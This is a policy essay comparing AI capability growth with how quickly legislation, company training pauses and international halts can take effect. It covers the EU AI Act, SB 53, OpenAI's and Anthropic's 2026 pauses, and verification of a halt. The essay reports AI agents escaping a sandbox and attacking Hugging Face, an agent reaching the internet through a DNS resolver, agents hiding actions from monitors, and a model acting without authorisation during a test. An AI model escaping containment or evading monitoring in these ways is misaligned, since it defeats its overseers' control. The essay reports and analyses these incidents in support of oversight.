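Enforcing a law also takes staff. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a September *New York Times* investigation that found the Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people. The Commission did not appoint the 60-member scientific panel that advises on the most advanced models until June. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it was unclear whether the Act applied.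 Even if fully enforced, the Act might therefore do little about dangers inside a company.

### California, New York and Britain

American states have been much faster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added most of its duties for developers in July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

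The work had begun earlier, in February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June 2025. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took 23 months, or more than six doublings, to bring a weaker law into force.

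New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Britain has no comparable law. The government said in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

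| Law and stage | Date | Months since proposal | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act in force | August 2024 | 39 | 10.8 |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 | 14 |
| AI Act, fines for breaking those duties | August 2026 | 63 | 18 |
| AI Act, last high-risk rules | August 2028 (planned) | 87 | 24 |
| SB 53 signed | September 2025 | 9 | 2.4 |
| SB 53 in force | January 2026 | 12 | 3.3 |
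| RAISE Act signed | December 2025 | 9 | 2.6 |
| RAISE Act in force | January 2027 (planned) | 22 | 6.1 |
| British AI bill | not introduced | 29 (since announcement) | 7.9 |

The last column applies each delay to a law proposed now. AI progress was slower when lawmakers were working on most of these laws. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, the AI Act's 39 months covered only 5.6 doublings.

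The states were faster partly because their laws require less. The AI Act covers uses from facial recognition to medical devices in 27 countries, while SB 53 mainly requires a few companies to disclose what they are doing. Disclosure can improve the warning, but it doesn't stop a dangerous model. States have started to go further. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require the most advanced developers to hire independent auditors.

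### Laws and orders made within weeks

Legislatures can act much faster in an emergency. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Forty-five days is less than half the current doubling time.

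In both cases the crisis was obvious, and few legislators wanted to be blamed for delaying the response. Much of the drafting had also already been done. After a pandemic exercise in 2016, British officials had prepared a bill for an influenza outbreak, which they adapted for the coronavirus. The US Justice Department sent Congress its proposals about a week after the attacks, and several of them sought powers that Congress had earlier declined to grant.

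Governments can be faster still when they already have the powers they need. England's stay-at-home order of March 2020 relied on a 1984 public health law. The US government has also acted on AI models without needing a vote in Congress. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security and used existing export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

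But the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. If officials can issue an order in days, they can usually also withdraw it in days, so a company may only need to wait or bargain to have it lifted.

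Some critics nevertheless want governments to rely more on their existing powers. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. Using existing laws would skip the proposal and passage stages, but it works only where one of those laws fits. Legislators wrote export controls, for example, to keep technology from foreign adversaries, not to decide whether a model is safe to use at home.

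### Why forecasts rarely speed up lawmaking

British officials drafted the influenza bill because they expected a pandemic, but Parliament passed a version of it only once people were dying. Keeping the bill in reserve was a sensible use of the warning, since most of its powers would have been hard to justify in a normal year.

Something similar has happened with AI, where warnings have produced draft legislation within days but no votes. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced that it was holding back Claude Mythos Preview, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later the bill had stalled, according to the *New York Times* investigation that Parekh summarises. Representative Ted Lieu proposed requiring an off switch after the Hugging Face incident, but could not interest enough colleagues.

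One explanation, from Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls*, is that near-misses have very little political effect. A test that catches a dangerous model before release rarely makes national headlines. A forecast gives the press even less to report, because nothing has happened yet. Legislators who put off acting on a forecast for a month see no immediate harm.

Even real harm may not lead to AI regulation if people don't connect it to AI in time. Leicht points out that a cyberattack carried out with AI may look like the work of an unusually capable group of hackers. Investigators might establish AI's role only after public attention has moved on. By then, lawmakers may have responded with stricter rules for the victims' network security without regulating the AI models.

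Forecasts also give little guidance on what a law should contain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls how hard it was to persuade policymakers in 2023 and 2024, when AI looked to most people like an ordinary consumer product. But he concedes that good rules would have been difficult to design even if policymakers had been willing, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. After an attack, by contrast, officials know at least which gap the attackers used.

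The June export order is an exception, since the government acted before any attack. The order required convincing one department, whereas a statute needs majorities in two chambers and usually a president's signature. A forecast therefore seems more likely to trigger an order than a law.

### The United States and Britain in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of several AI companies, including Amodei, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and create a board committee to review the results.

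Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day, he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth. The accord took effect without a vote, but nobody can fine a company for breaking it. It is a fast response to a warning mainly because it leaves out enforcement. Companies were already taking some of the steps it lists. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

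A federal AI law became more likely in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They take control in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists plans for independent testing of advanced models and clearer liability for the harm they cause. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that the party can't wait until the 2028 presidential election.

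There are many competing proposals. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes one by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban recursive self-improvement. It also describes one by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs to have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use, which would cover some of the internal dangers that the AI Act largely leaves out. Senator Mark Kelly wants technical and security agencies to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, and to publish the standards within six months.

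Democrats in Congress have many ideas for regulating AI, which may slow them down. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules.

The larger obstacle is a presidential veto. Congress can override one with two thirds of each chamber, normally 67 senators and 290 representatives. According to provisional counts from the morning after the election, the Democrats could have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives, so they would still need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity because it pushes Congress towards the light-touch rules that the libertarian Cato Institute favours.

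Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more optimistic about strong rules and expects a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first few months of 2027. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it after such a heavy defeat. Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted in the Reuters report, also thinks people underestimate the chances of legislation. Mills suggests that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, or that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress has to pass every year.

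If the law passes at the end of March 2027, as Hashim forecasts, it will have taken almost twelve months from when Trahan and Obernolte drafted their bill. If the law then gave agencies six months to write standards, as Kelly proposes, the standards would be ready about 18 months after the draft, or five doublings at the present pace. Regulators would also need staff. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs at the Food and Drug Administration. Real enforcement would therefore probably take longer than five doublings, and even that figure depends on a political forecast that could easily be wrong.

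In September, a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. On 30 November, he called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

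Negotiating the compact before passing the bill would delay regulation. If the G20 agreed on the compact only at the end of 2027, more than three and a half doublings would have passed since Burnham's speech. A statement of principles would not bind companies by itself, so Britain would still have to pass its bill and build up a regulator. One reason to wait is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law might have little power over them. But officials could draft the bill while diplomats negotiate.

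### The dispute over speed

Amodei's main complaint is that AI advances faster than governments make laws. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from a toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He judges that even the early steps governments were taking in mid-2026 were at least a year out of date, and a year now spans more than three doublings.

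Amodei defends a modest approach for 2023 and 2024, in which laws such as SB 53 made companies disclose their safety practices and so gathered evidence for stricter rules later. Now that the dangers are clearer, he proposes a system like the one for aircraft, in which independent testers would examine powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic might benefit if smaller rivals found it harder to comply with such a law, although the law would also give the government a power over Anthropic that it mostly lacks today.

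Kornbluh puts more weight on making government faster. Congress usually passes a vague law and leaves an agency to work out the details, which can take years, and an agency under pressure from industry may never finish. Kornbluh would have Congress write specific duties and firm deadlines into the statute, with default rules that take effect if the agency is late. The proposal follows a 1984 hazardous waste law that set deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency to decide how companies should treat each group of wastes. If the agency missed the final deadline, the law would ban companies from disposing of the remaining wastes on land, which gave companies a reason to want the agency to finish on time.

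Leicht objects that an alarm can speed up the wrong response. In the 1930s, German rearmament led France to work harder on the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the border. In 1940, German tanks went around it through the Ardennes forest. Leicht expects a similar risk in AI policy, because the first event to shock politicians may have little to do with the worst dangers. For example, a deepfake that causes a stock market panic could lead to a law about deepfakes. By the time a more serious danger appeared, parties would have taken their positions, and a second shock would move them less.

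Ramzanali and Lenhart have a related worry that quick fixes, like the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, make each later fix harder. They mention the idea, popular among AI executives, of an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and supervised by a government agency. A similar body could be set up quickly, but on its own it would lack most of what makes FINRA work. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create a new expert agency, which would probably take longer.

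The Patriot Act offers some evidence for the worry about haste. One section let investigators demand business records, and the government used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme that year, almost 14 years after passing the law. The section was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, to make mistakes easier to correct, but Congress kept renewing it.

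The best reply from Amodei's and Kornbluh's side is that hurried laws usually result from starting late. A legislature that has spent a year on a draft can pass it quickly after a shock, as Britain did in 2020, without having to improvise. Leicht largely agrees about preparation, and urges advocates to build broader coalitions beforehand and to get better at tracing harm back to AI while people are still paying attention. But Leicht rejects waiting for a shock in the belief that good policy will follow.

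Leicht's side can answer that drafts written early may also address the wrong risks. Amodei admits that under Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while the policy omitted some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a statute than in a company policy, which the company can rewrite in weeks. Kornbluh's default rules have the same weakness, because Congress would have to write them before anyone knew exactly what they were for.

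The long negotiations over the AI Act made the law better targeted but delayed its enforcement. The Commission proposed it about 18 months before ChatGPT's release, and the proposal dealt with matters such as facial recognition. The Parliament and the national governments added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so if the Act had passed in a year, it would not have had that chapter. But the Commission gained the power to fine the makers of those models only in August 2026, after Mythos Preview had already shown what such models could do.

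The value of acting quickly therefore depends on whether lawmakers can describe the danger in advance. They now can for cyberattacks, because AISI and others have tests that show when a model can break into a network, so waiting longer to legislate would add little accuracy. Loss of control is much harder to describe, which weakens Amodei's position. He writes that AI may soon call for much stricter measures, but advises against designing them yet. If Congress really takes several years, a law begun only after the danger is clear will come too late, unless lawmakers have already done most of the preparation.

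## How long it takes to pause or slow development

A company can pause its own training within days, because the people who decide also control the computers. A government could probably order every developer in its country to stop just as quickly, but it might lack the legal authority and would have to find out which computers to switch off. Rival countries starting from nothing would probably need more than a year to arrange a halt that they could check on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, so there are now real figures for how long a company takes.

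A company can pause either of two stages of training while continuing the other. Developers first *pretrain* a model on huge amounts of text and other data. They then improve it through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results.

### OpenAI's summer pause and the Astra test

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had broken out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing models, and that hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the company's first training pause to late July. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or use tools that might reach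 the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

That response was fast measured from the attack, but there had been earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff had decided there was no need to stop the test. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission and writing to each other on an improvised message board. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The response took more than a month from the first signal, and nearly all of that time went into noticing the problem and deciding to act.

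A second signal came in early August, this time from tests. After a few days of evaluating Astra, an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when told only the goal. On 7 August, the company announced that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

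OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, although the announcement of the pause on 18 August cited both the attack and the Astra result. The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, three weeks after the Astra announcement. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

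OpenAI could act within a day of its conclusion partly because it had settled much of the decision beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework already required the slowdown. The halt was partial, as smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company had not paused all research, training or products.

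Engineers used the time to isolate risky work from the internet, remove shared services that agents might exploit, and extend automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If this works, OpenAI can stop a single misbehaving run in about an hour.

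### The September pause

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numeric addresses. The agent wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and said it had paused training of its most capable models. One of its safety leads, Micah Carroll, wrote that all running of those models "remains stopped", which suggests the halt had begun before the announcement. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incident had occurred 11 days earlier, so the pause lasted at most that long and possibly only six days.

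The company had set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and attacking its own system again to look for others. Teams of AI agents did much of the attacking and found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. The search would probably have taken longer without the agents.

A pause this short can fix a specific vulnerability, but it seems less likely to settle whether the models will look for another. Reuters also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the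 company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by AISI. Anthropic has since built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a human, and it has cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

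Anthropic made its next decision without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. More than 100 staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities research, are moving to safety work.

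| Pause in 2026 | What set it off | Time from signal to action | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Incident (Hugging Face) | Hours to days; over a month from the first signs | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, Astra | Test | One day after the conclusion | Three weeks for the largest run | New security rules met |
| OpenAI, September | Incident (chatbot) | At most five days | Six to 11 days | Gap closed and system attacked again |
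| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents | Unclear | Several weeks | Unclear |
| Anthropic, next model | Company's own higher standard | No single signal | At least six weeks | Satisfactory security and alignment |

No company paused because a trend line was about to reach a threshold. Three of the five pauses came after models had done something they should not have, so there was no warning time left for that particular danger. The last row comes closest to trend-based warning. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. His company postponed a training run about two months later.

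### How much time a lone pause gains

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could take over AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the project's model, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

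Amodei's figure measures how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland's measures how much later dangerous models arrive. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and training existing models further, so pretraining that starts in January may produce a better model than it would have in November. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, but Amodei has made the claim publicly, and employees would know if it were false.

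Even a complete stop gains limited time, because other developers continue. If the leading company stops all work on more capable models, and its rivals don't change their pace, then

delay to the crossing = length of the pause or lead over the next developer, whichever is shorter

Suppose a company would cross a threshold in month nine, three months before its closest rival. If it pauses for two months, it crosses in month 11, still ahead of the rival. If it pauses for six, the rival crosses first, in month 12, so the first crossing comes three months later than it would have and the company loses its lead. The last three months of the pause don't delay the first crossing any further, although they may still make the company's own model safer.

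Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. By this formula, a pause by every American developer would delay the crossing by at most about a year, and a pause by one company alone could delay it by a few months. The true delays might be somewhat longer, because developers who train their models on the outputs of better ones would have less to copy once the leaders stopped.

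### Stopping every developer in one country

Rival companies can't easily agree to stop. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

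Congress has not given any agency a clear power to halt training, so a president who wanted to halt it would have to adapt powers meant for something else. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June restrict who can get access to a model, but they probably could not stop a company from training one in the United States. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct some industrial production and demand information from companies. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Using the act to forbid a training run would stretch it much further than the reporting requirement did.

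Courts can quickly undo an order that has a weak legal basis. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. An emergency halt to AI training could end the same way unless Congress had already passed a law authorizing it.

The European Union has more explicit powers. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market, but this would not stop the training, because most of the leading developers train their models elsewhere.

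Officials would also need to know what to switch off. The largest training sites should be easy to find because each uses as much electricity as a city and only a few companies own them. Smaller clusters are harder to find, especially if developers rent them through cloud companies or use sites abroad. A developer could split research experiments and some reinforcement learning across many such clusters.

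The same chips also run models for customers, so switching off whole data centres would interrupt services in hospitals, banks and government offices. Stopping only the training requires distinguishing it from the work done for customers. OpenAI's summer pause gives some idea of how long that takes. Although the company had full access to its own systems, after the Hugging Face attack its staff reviewed each type of work individually to decide whether it could safely resume. Four weeks later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new secure environments.

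A government would start with much less information. The White House learned of the Astra delay in August because OpenAI chose to tell it. I would guess from these cases that officials could stop the biggest runs within days or weeks if the companies cooperated, but would need months to find and check everything else. The current American government doesn't want to try. In September, Condon reports, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

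### A halt that several countries can check

Countries that distrust each other will want proof that everyone has stopped. They first have to count the advanced AI chips. A few companies make nearly all of them, so sales records are a good starting point, but inspectors would also have to trace smuggled and resold chips. Governments then have to declare their data centres and let inspectors compare the declared chips with those on site. Inspectors must also establish what the chips are doing, since a room full of chips looks much the same whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finally, the countries have to agree on how to respond to cheating.

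The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training that uses more than a set amount of computing power, with the limit well below the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips fit into two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to track far more than giant data centres.

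MIRI judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries put it into force at once, but that they lacked the political will. It also warned that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, inspectors will have to find smaller clusters, so inspection will get harder the longer governments wait.

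The more access countries allow, the less preparation the checking needs. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do the same job. Governments willing to admit foreign inspectors could start sooner than those that insist on keeping their models and customers secret, which would have to wait for devices that can confirm what a chip is doing without revealing anything else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, argues that countries' willingness to make an agreement can depend on whether they can tell if others are complying. If so, it makes sense to develop the devices before negotiations begin.

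The arms control negotiations with Iran are one example of how long a pause can take to arrange. In November 2013, Iran and six world powers agreed to an interim freeze of the most worrying parts of Iran's nuclear programme, and the freeze took effect 57 days later. The full agreement took until July 2015 to negotiate and another six months to put into force. Nearly 26 months passed between the interim deal and the start of the full one, enough time for AI time horizons to double about seven times at the present pace.

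A halt to AI would probably be slower in some ways. International inspectors had worked in Iran for years before 2013 and already knew its main sites, while AI has no comparable inspectorate. Iran was also one country under heavy sanctions, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, the two most powerful countries. But they might move faster if both feared the same thing.

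The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than a pause. In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help each side notice a problem sooner, but neither could use it to check that the other has stopped training.

### The dispute over stopping

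Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed safe development was possible. But he wants the industry to slow down, and supports steps such as a waiting period before companies use a new model for AI research.

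He also thinks the case for slowing down has become stronger. When people called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time, because researchers could learn little from such weak models about how powerful ones might go wrong. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI's leaders give another reason to continue. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but propose limits on how far it should surpass people.

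Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would provide time and show China that the United States was serious, and the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international deal to slow down. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland doubts that anyone will know how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. If alignment takes many years, a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time, because the American lead is much shorter.

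Amodei's own figures seem to support Lifland on this point. A lead of six to 12 months doesn't cover the extra year or two that he hopes for, unless the United States can lengthen it or China slows down too. He proposes both, through tighter chip export controls and talks with China. But if his plan depends that much on China, it is odd to treat an international pause as infeasible and international pacing as realistic. The better defence of his position is that pacing requires less of China, which might accept common safety tests long before it accepted inspectors in its data centres.

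Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the other half of the argument, that a careful company does more good by staying in the lead. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the leader's safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that rivals also copy the leader's speed, and that a company can set a good example from second place, a point Amodei partly concedes.

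In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley uses rough numbers to argue against one company stopping alone. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when the careful company gets to powerful AI first, but only 60 percent when a less careful rival does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 points.

That calculation assumes the rivals carry on as before. Suppose instead that the company's decision might lead to a general slowdown, and that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. If p is the probability that the others follow, stopping is the better choice when

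0.95p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.8

which means that p must be above about 57 percent. If the careful company's advantage were smaller, say 65 percent against 60, then p would only have to exceed 14 percent. People who disagree about stopping alone may therefore disagree mainly about how much safer their favourite company is.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI companies pause when a rival does. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the summer, but each was reacting to its own incidents. Those pauses lasted weeks, which is too short to show how competitors or governments would respond to a company that stopped for a year.

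A national pause like the one Lifland proposes would also have to produce results before the United States lost its lead over China. If China needs six to 12 months to catch up, American negotiators could not finish a 26-month process like Iran's in time. They could plausibly get an interim freeze, since Iran's took effect 57 days after the parties agreed on it, but only if inspectors were ready to check it.

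## Comparing warning time with response time

Response times range from about a month for one company's pause to nearly four years for protecting model weights against the most capable states. The table compares ten of them with the warning time for one threshold, a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). Models would reach that threshold 18 months after METR's report of 20 November 2026 at the old doubling time of seven months, or 9.5 months after it at the current 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the one before, they would reach it in 8.3 months. The last three columns give the margin in months.

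| Response | Response time | Seven-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's pause | 1 | +17 | +8.5 | +7.3 |
| Filters against misuse | 3 | +15 | +6.5 | +5.3 |
| Patch for a serious software flaw, written and installed | 3.5 | +14.5 | +6 | +4.8 |
| Isolated research environment (prototype) | 6 | +12 | +3.5 | +2.3 |
| State disclosure law (California) | 12 | +6 | −2.5 | −3.7 |
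| Hardening of a company's internal systems | 14 | +4 | −4.5 | −5.7 |
| US testing law with standards | 18 | 0 | −8.5 | −9.7 |
| International halt with inspections | 26 | −8 | −16.5 | −17.7 |
| EU AI Act in force | 39 | −21 | −29.5 | −30.7 |
| Weights protected to Security Level 5 | 46 | −28 | −36.5 | −37.7 |

Some of these times are rougher estimates than others. The figure for an international halt comes from Iran's nuclear deal, and the one for a US law depends on a forecast of what Congress will do. The 46 months for Security Level 5 (SL5) run from March 2025, when the task force behind the standard started work, to the middle of its 2028–29 target. The table has no row for alignment methods because nobody has a credible estimate of how long they would take.

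The four fastest responses are ready in time on every trend, and the three slowest are late even at the older seven-month doubling time. The three in between are on time if capability doubles every seven months but late if it doubles every 3.6 months. Acceleration doesn't change which responses are on time, because the threshold is less than three doublings away. It matters more for a threshold of one working year, where the US law would be four months early at a steady 3.6 months per doubling but three months late if progress accelerates.

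The seven-month column could become relevant again if growth slows. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, put growth at about ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning had driven the faster growth, and that this boost would fade once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. Ten times a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which METR still found in November, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then. It could still come in 2027.

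Most of the response times don't include the time needed to notice the warning and decide what to do. If those steps take three months, the margin for the isolated environment at the current pace falls from 3.5 months to half a month.

Some of the work, however, has already begun. Anthropic plans to finish hardening its systems by 1 July 2027, about two months before models would reach the working month. If Congress passes a testing law by the end of March and agencies write standards within six months, the US law would be about one month late instead of 8.5 months late.

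### Treating both times as uncertain

Both numbers behind the margin of −2.5 months could easily be wrong by several months, so it is more useful to estimate how likely a response is to be ready in time.

One simple method is to assume that each time follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each time then can't be negative, and it is as likely to be less than half its median as more than double it. The calculation below uses a standard deviation of 0.5 for the natural logarithm of each time, which gives the true time about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the median.

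That range runs from 5.8 to 15.7 months for a median warning of 9.5 months, and from 7.3 to 19.8 months for a median response time of 12 months. Possible errors in the human task times behind METR's estimates give a similar range for the warning, 5 to 14 months. The spread for responses is more of a guess, since few have been timed more than once.

A response is in time if the warning time divided by the response time is at least 1. For a 12-month response, the calculation goes as follows:

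1. Divide the median warning by the median response: 9.5 ÷ 12 = 0.79.
2. Take the natural logarithm, which is −0.23. A result of zero would mean even odds.
3. Combine the two spreads by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root: √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71.
4. Divide −0.23 by 0.71, which gives −0.33.
5. Look up what share of a bell curve lies below −0.33 standard deviations. The answer is 37 percent, which is the chance that the response is ready in time.

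The same steps give the other chances in this table.

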